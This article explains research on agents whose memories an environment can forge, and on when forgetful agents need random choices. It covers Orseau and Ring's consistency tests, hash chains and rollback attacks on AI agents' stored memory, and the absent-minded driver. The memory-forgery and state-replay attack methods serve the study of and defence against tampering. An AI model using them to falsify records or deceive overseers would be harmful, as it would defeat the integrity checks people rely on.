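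Orseau and Ring add that the environment can learn more about the agent this way than the agent can detect. For example, someone bargaining with the agent could make an offer, note the reply, erase the exchange and start again with a different offer. In the table, the environment has received 200 choices from the agent, but the agent knows of only 100.

### Adding a trustworthy clock

An agent could detect these cuts with a clock that the environment cannot alter. After 20 rounds, the clock would show 200 steps, but the record would hold only 100. Orseau and Ring call a memory watch-consistent if it has exactly as many pairs as there have been interactions. Assuming such a clock is a substantial concession, because it puts one part of the agent's hardware beyond the environment's reach.

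With the clock in place, an environment that alters an observation from, say, ten steps ago must also fill in the actions the agent would have taken since then. It has to predict these actions, because rewinding the agent and letting it run again would take extra time, which the clock would show.

If an agent runs an ordinary deterministic program, some environment can always forge a memory that passes both tests. The environment could choose any observations, run the agent's policy on them and record the resulting actions. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses a similar construction for another purpose. Given any computable policy, it defines an environment that runs the policy and gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy selects and 1 for any other. Universal agents looked like a possible exception, because no program computes their policies exactly and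 every environment in Orseau and Ring's model is a program.

Orseau and Ring give their answers for these agents as three "statements", which they support with informal arguments because full proofs would need additional formalism.

According to Statement 1, some environment can modify the prediction-seeking agent's memory infinitely often while every version remains policy-consistent and watch-consistent. The argument begins with two simple environments, one that always adds the observation 0 to the record and one that always adds 1. Solomonoff's method makes a limited number of errors in each, so the agent soon predicts perfectly. Orseau and Ring conclude that from some step onwards its behaviour is computable, for instance because it always repeats the same action.

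Suppose the agent has settled in both environments by step 100. A third environment adds zeros for the first 100 steps. At step 101 it replaces the memory with the one the agent would have had after 101 steps of ones, including the actions it would have taken. At step 102 it switches back to zeros, and it continues to alternate. By step 1,000 it has made 900 modifications, and the agent could not have detected any of them. The environment needs a list of the agent's first 100 actions in each simple environment and a rule for the later ones. A program containing any given finite list exists, even if nobody can work out what the list is, so such an environment exists, although the argument doesn't show how to find it.

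The argument is weakest where it infers computable behaviour from good predictions. The bound on prediction errors does not rule out an agent that predicts every observation correctly but chooses between two almost equally good actions by a calculation that no program can finish.

Statement 2 makes the same claim about reward-seeking agents such as AIXI, and there is better evidence that these agents are predictable. Orseau, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, had proved that AIXI is sometimes suboptimal and extended the result to every prior that stays fixed over time. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the proof works mainly by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, attribute this to the agent's preference for present over future reward, which gives it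 little reason to explore. Orseau and Ring infer that an AIXI that has stopped exploring settles on computable behaviour in some environments, which lets the alternating memories work as before.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent may be harder to deceive

In Statement 3, Orseau and Ring reach the more optimistic conclusion that no environment can modify the knowledge-seeking agent's memory infinitely many times while keeping it policy-consistent and watch-consistent. They argue that the agent's behavior cannot be predicted indefinitely because the agent gains by ruling out hypotheses about its environment.

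Suppose a program could predict all of the agent's actions. Two environments could then return the same observation whenever the agent takes the predicted action and different observations if it takes another. The agent would never take another action, so it would never learn which environment it was in. But Orseau had proved that this agent explores its world optimally in the long run, for a class of horizon functions. Orseau and Ring see a contradiction and conclude that no program can keep predicting the agent. They expect a forger to need such predictions, so they conclude that the forger must eventually fail.

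Orseau and Ring note that a forger might not need to predict anything if it could transform the real record into a different one that also fits the policy. Swapping all the 0s and 1s would not work, because the agent's first action is always the same and the swapped record would start with the wrong one. But they have not shown that every other transformation fails.

The appeal to Orseau's earlier proof is also shaky. Leike and Hutter report that his original knowledge-seeking agent achieves the best possible value in the long run in deterministic computable environments. They credit only a later version (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*) with also learning what untaken actions would have led to. The contradiction seems to require this ability, because the two environments differ only in their response to an action the agent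 never takes. The argument may therefore suit the 2013 agent better.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says the original agent might also stare forever at a television showing static because it mistakes noise for information. The 2013 agent does not make this mistake.

Even if Statement 3 is true, its practical value is limited. "Finitely many" could mean a thousand, and a single false memory might send a robot over a cliff. The argument also depends on a policy that no program can compute. A knowledge-seeking agent on a real computer would run an ordinary program, and if that program were deterministic, some environment could run it too.

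### Encrypting the record

Orseau and Ring considered whether a reward-seeking agent could protect its history by encrypting it. But the agent can affect its memory only through its actions, and in the environment that always adds 0, no action changes which observation the environment writes. Encryption could help only in environments where the agent has some way to write to its own memory.

An agent could detect altered memories by attaching a message authentication code to each entry. This is a short tag calculated from the data and a secret key. A forger without the key cannot make a valid tag for altered data. But if the key is in the same memory as the record, the forger can read it and make valid tags for false entries, so the key must be stored in hardware that the environment cannot reach.

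Security researchers face the same problem in current AI agents, which store their past reasoning, actions and observations between tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of threats and defences, describes a record built from hashes. A hash function $H$ turns any data into a short fingerprint. At each step, the system combines the fingerprint of the new thought $th_t$, action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$ with the previous result:

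$$\text{Root}_t = H\bigl(\text{Root}_{t-1} \,\|\, H(th_t \,\|\, a_t \,\|\, o_t)\bigr),$$

where $\|$ means that one piece of data follows another. Changing the observation at step 5 changes the root at step 5 and at every step after it, so anyone who holds the correct latest root can detect the change. The survey calls the resulting trail "immutable", but this holds only while the latest root is safe. Calculating the chain requires no secret, so an attacker who can overwrite the root can rebuild everything from step 5 onwards. An attacker can also restore the record as it stood at step 5, together with the root from that time, and this older chain is perfectly valid.

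Restoring an old state is close to the method in Theorem 2. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents that run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or change. The machine's operator can restore the agent to an old state and give it different inputs the second time, which splits its memory into inconsistent versions. According to the survey, this can happen unless the system has additional protection to keep its state consistent. A protected counter that can only increase would provide some of that protection, as Orseau and Ring's clock does.

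According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), methods for securing an agent's long-term memory are much less mature than methods for securing a single run of a model. Current systems offer only partial ways to check where a record came from and whether it is the latest version.

### Exploring more and choosing at random

If AIXI is easy to deceive because it stops exploring, its designers could make it explore more. Orseau and Ring accept that a suitable exploration strategy would let it eventually learn every environment, though it would lose Pareto optimality. But an agent that is meant to maximize reward cannot explore all the time. Lattimore and Hutter's weaker standard of long-run success requires an agent to do as well as possible on average, so an agent that meets it can keep exploring forever only if it explores less and less often.

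An agent that explored at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would explore ten times in its first 1,000 steps. Between steps 512 and 1,024, it would only use what it had already learned. Orseau and Ring argue that a forger could still deceive the agent if the forger can predict when these stretches occur. The forger could, for instance, alter the record during a stretch and restore it before the agent explores again. Exploring more often would shorten the stretches but further reduce the agent's reward. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for some ways of discounting future rewards, no agent can meet even the weaker standard.

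Choosing at random is a more direct way to become unpredictable, and it has a separate use for agents whose memory can change. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes an agent that can choose at random when another agent might be predicting it. The random values must come from a source inside the agent that others cannot see. The book calls the situation "hopeless" for an agent with no private random values.

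But random choices also weaken the agent's own test, because its policy no longer determines each action. If the robot chooses left or right with equal probability, all records of 20 turns are equally probable and none is evidence of forgery. If it turns left with probability 0.9, the probability of ten or more right turns in 20 is about 7 in a million, so such a record is strong evidence of a fault, though not proof. The agent could not statistically detect a forger that picked the recorded turns with the same probabilities as the robot. Only an action to which the policy gives probability zero proves that the record is false. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could verify its history.

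The agent could save its random values and use them to recalculate each choice, but a forger could change the saved values too unless they were in protected storage. The agent in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* labels each action in its history as random or not, so it could still test the actions labeled as not random. This test would achieve little in Orseau and Ring's model, because the environment writes the labels along with everything else.

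### When the code may have changed

The test also assumes that the agent's current program is the one it used in the past. Suppose a fault replaces the robot's program overnight with one that always turns left. The log correctly shows that the robot turned right the day before, but the new program would have turned left, so the robot rejects a true memory. The robot could also accept a false memory if the environment can write to both the log and the program. The environment could then write a false history and install a program that would have chosen every action in it.

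The test can go wrong without an attack, since a software update or further training also changes the policy. The robot could keep its old programs and use each one to check the part of the log from when it ran. But those copies, and the records of when each was in use, would need the same protection as the log.

Action corruption can also cause a mismatch, even if the log accurately records the turn that the robot made and the program is unchanged. If code and hardware can fail as well as memory, the agent can tell from a mismatch that something went wrong, but not which of the three failed.

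## Why forgetful agents can need random choices

An agent can also lose part of its record while everything it still believes remains true, and this loss can change its best policy. Suppose a camera at the warehouse entrance shows the robot which aisle the barrier is in. If the robot still has the picture when it reaches the fork, the best policy is to take the clear aisle, and it reaches the bay every time. If a fault has erased the picture and the barrier is on the right with probability 0.8, the best policy is always to turn left, which succeeds on 80% of trips.

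Game theorists say a decision problem has imperfect recall when the agent forgets something it once knew or did. They draw the possible histories as a tree and group the points the agent cannot tell apart into information sets, each corresponding to one memory state. The agent has perfect recall if, for each information set, it reaches every point in the set through the same earlier information sets and actions. Unlike an agent with a counterfeit memory, a forgetful agent can know exactly what sort of thing it forgets and plan for it.

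The robot with the erased picture gains nothing from choosing at random. If it turned left with probability 0.9, it would succeed on only 74% of trips. But with some kinds of forgetting, every fixed choice works badly.

### An environment that pays for a change of action

Orseau and Ring give an extreme case in their Theorem 3. The environment again writes the agent's whole next memory, and it works like this:

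1. At step 1 it ignores the agent's action, writes $o_0$ to the memory and pays nothing.
2. At step 2 it keeps its own record of the agent's action, $a_2$, and writes $o_0$ again, with no reward.
3. At every later step it compares the new action with $a_2$. If they are the same, it writes $o_0$ and pays 0. If they differ, it writes $o_1$ and pays 1.

The symbol $o_0$ can be blank and need not give the agent any false information. A deterministic agent reads it at step 2 and turns, say, left. At step 3 it reads the same symbol and follows the same rule, so it turns left again and the environment gives no reward. This repeats forever, however much computing power the agent has.

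An agent that picks each of its $|A|$ actions with equal probability chooses an action other than $a_2$ with probability $1 - 1/|A|$, so that is its long-run average reward. Orseau and Ring give the average as $1/|A|$, which is the probability of repeating $a_2$ and getting no reward. The two formulas agree when there are two actions, but with four, the average reward in the environment they define is 0.75, while their formula gives 0.25. The theorem still holds because it needs only some positive gap between the random agent and the deterministic one. The correction makes the result slightly stronger, since the gap widens as the number of actions grows.

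The agent can also do better here than choosing every action with equal probability, because it needs randomness only while its memory holds $o_0$. After a rewarded step the memory holds $o_1$, so the agent knows that its last action differed from $a_2$. Suppose the robot can turn left, turn right or wait. It could toss a coin between left and right whenever it reads $o_0$, and always wait when it reads $o_1$. Eventually the coin toss leads to a rewarded step, and the robot waits from then on. It cannot have waited at step 2, so it gets a reward of 1 in every cycle.

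Orseau and Ring conclude that random policies are "fundamentally necessary in certain universes (perhaps our own)". Their proof shows that such universes are possible, but not that ours is one. In an opposite environment, which pays only for repeating $a_2$, every deterministic agent would get 1 per step, while the agent that chooses all actions with equal probability would average $1/|A|$. The theorem is therefore a reason for designers to consider random policies, but not to expect them to do better in general.

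### Two states that look the same

Orseau and Ring compare their theorem to an earlier result about partial observation, from Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994). That paper studied memoryless policies, which choose an action from the latest observation alone. Its main example has two hidden states that produce the same observation, and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the second state. In the second, B gives a reward of $R$ and moves it back. The wrong action gives a reward of $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

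With $R = 1$ and the discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, the totals are as follows.

| Policy | Rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action, at best | 1 once, then −1 for ever | −8 |
| A fair coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| A and B in turn, at worst | −1 once, then 1 for ever | 8 |
| The right action every time, for an agent that sees the state | 1 for ever | 10 |

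Increasing $R$ can make every gap in the table arbitrarily large. Choosing by coin flip does much better than any fixed choice, but much worse than alternating between the two actions, which requires the agent to remember its last action.

A hidden state alone does not create a need to randomise. The warehouse robot in the first example could not see the barrier either, but it gained nothing from random choices because it remembered its first trip. An agent with a full memory would not need to randomise here either, since the first reward would reveal which state it was in. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, state the general rule that a single agent with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomising, however little it observes.

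Singh and colleagues did without memory because methods that estimate the hidden state usually assume that the number of states is known, and can need a great deal of data and computing time. But without memory, there may be no policy that is best from every observation. In another of their examples, the agent has only one real decision, and raising the probability of action A makes one observation more valuable and another less. They therefore propose judging a policy by its value over a distribution of states. Standard Q-learning, which learns a value for each action and picks the highest, is a poor fit for these problems because it looks for a deterministic policy. In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1994) offered a computationally tractable method that searches random memoryless policies instead.

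### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example of useful randomness comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The exit at the first junction leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The exit at the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The junctions look the same to him, and he knows he will not remember whether he has already passed one.

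No fixed rule gets him home. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability $p$ at each junction, choosing afresh each time. He reaches home with probability $p(1-p)$ and the motel with probability $p^2$, so his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin gives 1.25.

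The driver has to toss the coin at each junction. If he tossed it once in the bar and followed the result all night, he would only be choosing between the two fixed rules, which score 0 and 1, so his average score could not be more than 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein also call a problem absent-minded if the agent can be in the same memory state twice in a single run. Without absent-mindedness, every random policy has a fixed policy that does at least as well, a result they credit to Isbell in 1957. If a memory state occurs at most once in a run, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities the agent uses there, so moving all the probability to the best action cannot lower the payoff. Doing this for one memory state after another turns the random policy into a fixed one. The driver's $p$ applies twice on the same trip, so the expected payoff contains a $p^2$ term and can peak at a value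 of $p$ between 0 and 1.

They also prove a converse. For any absent-minded problem, one can choose payoffs that make a random policy better than every fixed one. It is enough to reward only a history in which the agent takes two different actions in the same memory state, since a fixed policy never does that. The drive home and the escape from $o_0$ in Orseau and Ring's environment are both such histories. The robot with the erased picture reaches the fork only once per trip, so turning left every time was good enough.

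### A plan that seems to change at the junction

The driver became famous because of a puzzle about what he should think on the road. A driver who cannot randomise decides in the bar to continue at every junction. When he reaches one, he considers himself equally likely to be at either, so exiting seems to be worth half of 4, or 2, against 1 for continuing. He now wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. But if he plans to exit at every junction, he must be at the first one, where exiting is worth 0, so he should continue.

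The conflict remains when he can randomise. If he makes 900 trips and continues with probability 2/3 at each junction, he reaches the first junction 900 times and the second 600 times, so at any given arrival he is at the first with probability 0.6. If he treats this 0.6 as fixed, the best probability of continuing from now on is 1/3, which appears to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But if he reasoned this way on all 900 trips, he would get home 200 times, as before, and reach the motel only 100 times instead of 400. His average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1.

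The figure of 1.6 is suspicious because the plan was worth 4/3 in the bar and nothing has happened since. A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, attributes the difference to double counting. The 600 trips that end at home or at the motel each reach both junctions, so an average over all 1,500 arrivals counts their payoffs twice, although the driver collects each only once.

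Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. In their view, a driver at a junction can decide only what to do there. He cannot decide for the other junction, and he knows that whatever reasoning he follows at one he will follow at the other. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 wherever else he has to choose. Exiting now is worth

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6,$$

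and continuing is worth

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6,$$

where the 2 is what he expects on arriving at the second junction. The two options are equally good, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. Their companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), restates the conclusion: the decision that is optimal in the bar is also optimal on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved a version of this for every finite problem with imperfect recall.

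The best plan passes this test, but bad plans can pass too. Suppose the robot must choose an aisle at each of two switches and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets 2 for choosing right twice, 1 for choosing left twice and nothing for a mixture. Choosing left twice passes the test, because changing either choice alone reduces the reward from 1 to nothing. Sometimes no available plan passes. Wei Dai points out that if the driver cannot randomise, neither fixed rule passes, even though always continuing is clearly better than always exiting.

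In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a survey of the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when he will soon face an identical situation. If he assumes that his new rule will also apply at any later junction, the only policy he will not want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19, less than the original plan. In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997), Gilboa avoids the problem by requiring that no memory state occur twice on one path, and treats the driver as two agents who each take the other's behaviour as given. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the resulting game has an extra solution, in which one agent exits and the other continues, and that this solution is worth 2, which a single driver could never achieve.

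The dispute matters less to someone building a forgetful agent than to the driver. A designer chooses the policy before the run begins, as the driver does in the bar, and continuing with probability 2/3 earns the most over many trips whichever account of the junction is correct. The dispute becomes a practical problem if the agent recalculates its policy during the run. Wei Dai says the agent should then work out again the plan the driver would make in the bar, and follow it. This gives the right behaviour without using the probability of being at the first junction, though he admits that omitting this probability is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver knows.

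### How hard it is to find the best forgetful policy

Designers sometimes make an agent forget on purpose. The first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em poker relied on simplified models of the game that discarded unimportant parts of the past, which left more room for detail about the present. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues also mention a driving assistant that is not allowed to store information about the driver, and a recommendation system whose copies run on many phones and do not communicate during the day. Without random choices, the recommendation system would show every user the same content, and its designers would learn very little from the results.

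One line of calculus gives the best $p$ for the driver, but larger problems are much harder. If the agent has perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Tewolde and colleagues show that the task is NP-hard when the agent has imperfect recall, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

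As in the driver's formula, expected payoff is always a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, with higher powers when the same memory state occurs more often. Tewolde and colleagues show that, conversely, any polynomial can be turned into a decision problem with imperfect recall. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial, which may have many peaks. The problem is hard even when the agent has a single memory state and no run is longer than three moves. The best probabilities can be irrational numbers, which no computer can write out in full.

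A less demanding goal is to find a policy that passes Aumann, Hart and Perry's test. Tewolde and colleagues prove that these policies are exactly the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum, so a program can look for them by climbing the slope of the payoff function. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, find that this takes only polynomial time if moderate precision is enough. But a policy that passes the test can earn much less than the best policy. In one of the 2023 examples, such a policy earns 0 and the best policy earns 5/4.

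Finding the best policy can be hard even without absent-mindedness. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) considers timeable problems, where every decision can be assigned a time so that no memory state occurs at two different times. A timeable problem cannot be absent-minded, so some fixed policy is always optimal. A clock can therefore remove the need for random choices. Finding the best fixed policy is still NP-hard, even if an answer within a constant distance of the best is enough.

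Some kinds of forgetting are easier to handle. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) shows that any problem without absent-mindedness can be rewritten so that the agent forgets only its own past actions, and it identifies new classes of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The rewriting must sometimes take a lot of computation, because otherwise it would make the NP-hard cases easy. Adding memory is not a simple solution for the designer either, because the benefit is hard to calculate. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) proves that computing how much an agent would gain from remembering is intractable in general.

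These results concern the worst case. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. But it also reports that memoryless policies often perform fairly well in practice, and that learning methods that directly optimize total reward often find good ones.

### Seeds, clocks and notes

Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a deterministic program that starts from a stored number called a seed. A forgetful agent could apparently store a seed and remain deterministic, but whether this works depends on what changes between one choice and the next.

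If only the seed survives, the driver feeds the same seed and the same memory into the same program at both junctions, so he takes the same action twice. Using the seed is equivalent to tossing a coin in the bar, and his expected payoff can never exceed 1. In Orseau and Ring's environment, an agent that relies on such a seed earns 0 forever.

Random-number programs normally update their stored number after each use. If the updated number survives, the two junctions no longer share a memory state, and the driver can behave as if he were tossing coins. But he then has a working memory, and he can do better with it than imitate a coin. With one surviving bit, he could continue at the first junction, flip the bit, and exit at the second, for a payoff of 4. The same bit would let an agent in Orseau and Ring's environment turn left at step 2 and right at every later step, for a reward of 1 each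 time, and would let the agent in Singh and colleagues' example alternate between A and B.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a finite problem has an optimal deterministic policy whenever the agent's surviving memory ensures that no memory state occurs twice in a run. A reliable clock is enough, even if the agent forgets everything else. If no memory survives, the agent needs a source that gives a fresh random result at every choice, such as electrical noise in a circuit. An ordinary random-number program will repeat its previous choice if a fault restores the entire machine, including the program's stored number, to an earlier state.

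A seed that never changes still has one use, coordinating choices the agent makes in different memory states. Tewolde and colleagues describe a footballer taking a penalty who must choose a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. If she tossed a coin for each choice, they would often differ, and if she always chose left, the goalkeeper would learn to dive that way. A stored coin toss lets her choose left twice on half of her kicks and right twice on the other half. Without a goalkeeper, she wouldn't need the stored toss because she could choose left both times. Tewolde and colleagues exclude such devices from their main analysis because they amount to a form of memory.

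A mark the agent leaves in its surroundings can replace a surviving bit of memory. The driver could hang a scarf on the signpost at the first junction if the same post were visible from the second. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out external aids by assumption, so their result about tossing coins does not apply to a driver with a scarf. This method works if the agent's action leaves a mark that lasts until the next choice and the agent can see it then. The mark can be very small. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send the order to fire. Similarly, the warehouse robot could turn its front wheel towards the clear aisle before the fault erased the picture, raising its success rate from 80% to 100%.

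In Orseau and Ring's environment, the agent cannot leave such a note before the first rewarded step. The environment writes $o_0$ regardless of what the agent tries to record, so the agent can escape only by choosing at random.

Notes also bring back the risk of false information. Suppose the driver exits whenever he sees a scarf, but on some trips a stranger has already hung one at the first junction. He then exits too early and gets 0 instead of the 4 he gets on other trips. Relying on the scarf still gives him a higher average payoff than his best random policy, as long as the stranger interferes on fewer than two-thirds of his trips.

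## What to believe when only the present memory is available

The driver could decide whether to rely on the scarf because he knew how often the stranger interfered. Orseau and Ring also consider a "modification-aware" agent, which lacks this kind of background knowledge. It knows that the environment can rewrite its memory, but it can reason only from its own program and its present memory state $m$. It doesn't know which environment it is in, what it did before or how many steps have passed.

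An agent that has access only to its present memory $m$ could choose its whole policy before it has anything to forget. Or it could infer from $m$ which environments probably produced that memory, and choose an action that suits them.

### Choosing the whole policy in advance

At the start the memory is empty, so the agent is uncertain only about its environment. Orseau and Ring define the value of a policy $\pi$ at that moment as

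$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{\nu} \rho(\nu)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\lambda),$$

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid m) \sum_{o} \nu(o \mid h, a)\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(o) + V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h\,a\,o)\bigr].$$

Here $\rho(\nu)$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$, $h$ is the true history, $m$ is the last memory state in $h$, and $u(o)$ is the utility of the memory state the environment writes next. The environment can respond to all of $h$, but the policy receives only $m$. The best policy has the highest $V^{\pi}$ among all stochastic policies that a program can approximate.

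Suppose a damaged cable is equally likely to run under either of two warehouse aisles, and it wipes a robot's memory when the robot drives over it. The robot's memory reads "start" before the trip and either "blank" or "intact" at the loading bay, and neither word shows which way the robot turned. The robot earns 1 for correctly reporting which aisle has the cable. One policy is to turn left at "start", report the left aisle at "blank" and report the right aisle at "intact". This policy earns 1 whichever aisle has the cable, and the robot never has to calculate the probability of a blank memory.

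Orseau and Ring find this definition "not very informative" because it gives no probability for $m$. They want the agent to be able to judge from its memory which environment it is probably in.

### The probability of a memory state

A rough estimate for the probability of $m$ is $2^{-K(m)}$, which makes simple memories more probable than complicated ones. But this says nothing about where the memory came from. Orseau and Ring therefore begin with a passive agent, which takes no actions and only receives a series of memory states. For deterministic environments $q$ with prior weights $w_q$, they define

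$$\rho^{*}(m) = \sum_{q} w_q \,\frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the memory state that $q$ writes at step $t$ and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the time weights $\gamma_t$. Each environment contributes its prior weight times the weighted share of steps at which it writes $m$. Dividing one environment's contribution by the total gives the probability that the agent is in that environment. For a stochastic environment, the probability of writing $m$ at step $t$ replaces the simple yes or no.

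An environment that always writes $m$ gets the full share of 1. If an environment writes every possible memory state once and writes $m$ at step 10, its share is $\gamma_{10}/\Gamma$, or about 0.039 with the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on.

The time weights are necessary because the agent doesn't know the time and cannot treat all times as equally probable. Infinitely many steps with the same positive probability would add up to infinity, and an environment that writes $m$ forever would have an infinite count of occurrences. The weights must therefore shrink over time, which favours early steps.

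### The regress between past and future

The calculation becomes circular once the agent can act. A robot that reaches the bay with a blank memory knows that it drove over the cable, so it needs to know which way it turned. That depends on what its policy chose at "start". But choosing well there required predicting what the robot would report with a blank memory, which is what the robot is now trying to work out.

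In longer problems the circle becomes an infinite regress. To evaluate an action, the agent simulates itself one step later with a new memory state. The simulated agent doesn't know its past either, so it has to simulate itself in every earlier state that could have led there, and each of those simulated agents has to look ahead again. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past and only has to work out its future.

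Orseau and Ring stop the regress by leaving the policy out of the agent's beliefs about the past. They consider every sequence of actions the agent could have taken and divide by the number of sequences of the same length:

$$\rho^{*}(m) = \sum_{q} w_q \,\frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t} \gamma_t\, \frac{N_q(m,t)}{|A|^{t}}.$$

$N_q(m,t)$ is the number of action sequences of length $t$ after which $q$ writes $m$, and $|A|^t$ is the total number of action sequences of that length. The agent reasons as if it had chosen all its past actions uniformly at random. According to the paper, equations similar to AIXI's could then define the best policy, but the paper does not write them out.

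In the warehouse, one of the two possible turns leads to a blank memory wherever the cable is. The robot therefore considers the cable equally likely to be in either aisle, whether its memory is blank or intact. If it breaks ties by choosing left, it always reports the left aisle and is right half the time, whereas the policy chosen in advance was right every time.

### Two ten-bit memories

Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with three environments for an agent whose actions are 0 and 1:

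- The copycat environment writes the agent's actions so far into its memory.
- The static environment writes the same string $m$ at every step. There is one such environment for each possible string.
- The print-ones environment writes one 1 after the first step, two after the second and so on.

Suppose the agent's memory holds ten random bits. The copycat environment could have produced them only at step 10, and only if the agent's ten actions matched them, which is one sequence in 1,024. The static environment writes the same string at every step whatever the agent does, but its program has to contain that string. The print-ones environment can't produce it. If the memory holds ten ones, the static program is shorter and the print-ones environment becomes possible, but only at step 10.

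Suppose the three programs are equally long apart from the static program's string. The random string adds 10 bits to that program, while ten ones add only 4, enough to write the number ten in binary. (The true lengths depend on the universal machine, and for strings this short the choice of machine could outweigh everything else.) The results below use the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, with every contribution scaled up by the same factor.

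| Environment | Random string: contribution | Probability | Ten ones: contribution | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat | 0.039 | 3.7% | 0.039 | 0.04% |
| Static | 1 | 96.3% | 64 | 61.7% |
| Print-ones | 0 | 0% | 39.7 | 38.3% |

The probabilities assume that there are no other environments. Orseau and Ring conclude that the copycat environment has little effect on the probability of a string, since even environments with longer programs contribute more to it. But the copycat environment could still determine what the agent does, because it is the only one of the three in which the agent's actions make any difference. An agent choosing among these hypotheses can therefore ignore the other two, however probable they are.

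### How much depends on the discount

The static environment will write ten ones again at the next step, while the print-ones environment will write eleven. The agent's prediction depends heavily on the time weights. If the weights halve at each step, the print-ones environment's probability falls from 38% to 1.5%, because step 10 now has very little weight.

Orseau and Ring also consider the weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-K(t)}$, which are as close to uniform as possible and are larger for step numbers that are easy to describe. If $K(10)$ is 4 bits and the weights add up to one, the static and print-ones environments each have a probability of almost exactly 50%. These weights also make the copycat environment more probable for long random strings. For 100 random bits, the static environment outweighs it by about 340,000 to one with the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, but by only 128 to one with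 $2^{-K(t)}$ if $K(100)$ is 7 bits.

### Counting a memory state once or many times

The agent would not need time weights if it counted only the first time each environment writes $m$. Orseau and Ring mention this option but doubt that it would give the right probability in general. Piccione and Rubinstein faced a similar choice earlier, in their work on forgetful agents. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a memory state occurs once or twice in a run. Counting every occurrence gives a probability of 1/3 that the current run has only one. Dividing each run's probability equally among its occurrences gives 1/2, and so does counting only first occurrences.

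An agent that assigns probability 1/2 to being in the run with one occurrence can lose money. Suppose that at each occurrence someone offers it a bet that pays \$1.10 in the run with one occurrence and loses \$1 in the run with two. The bet looks worth 5 cents, so the agent accepts it every time. In the run with two occurrences it accepts twice and loses \$2, so it loses an average of 45 cents per run. Even so, Piccione and Rubinstein consider both ways of counting reasonable and take no firm view.

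The loss also depends on how the agent evaluates the bet. If it realises that it will accept both offers or neither, it counts the loss as \$2 and declines, even with a probability of 1/2. But this reasoning goes wrong when the agent's probabilities already count every occurrence. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) gives an example with two equally likely runs, one with a single occurrence and one with two. Choosing left pays 5 in the first run, and choosing right pays 2 at each occurrence in the second. In advance, left is worth 2.5 and right is worth 2. An agent that counts every occurrence and also treats its choice as settling both occurrences compares 1/3 × 5 with 2/3 × 4, and chooses right. It has counted the second occurrence twice, in the probability and again in the payoff. Tewolde and colleagues match each way of counting with its own decision rule,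 so a designer can't settle whether to count only the first occurrence or every one without also choosing how the agent will decide.

### Past actions as coin tosses

Treating past actions as random has a more damaging effect. The copycat environment is the only one of the three in which the agent's memory contains exactly what it did. Suppose the agent's policy is always to output 1. In the copycat environment, its memory at step 10 would then be certain to contain ten ones. The formula instead treats ten ones in a row as a coincidence, so it gives the copycat environment a probability of 0.04%. If the agent took its policy into account, that probability would rise to 28%.

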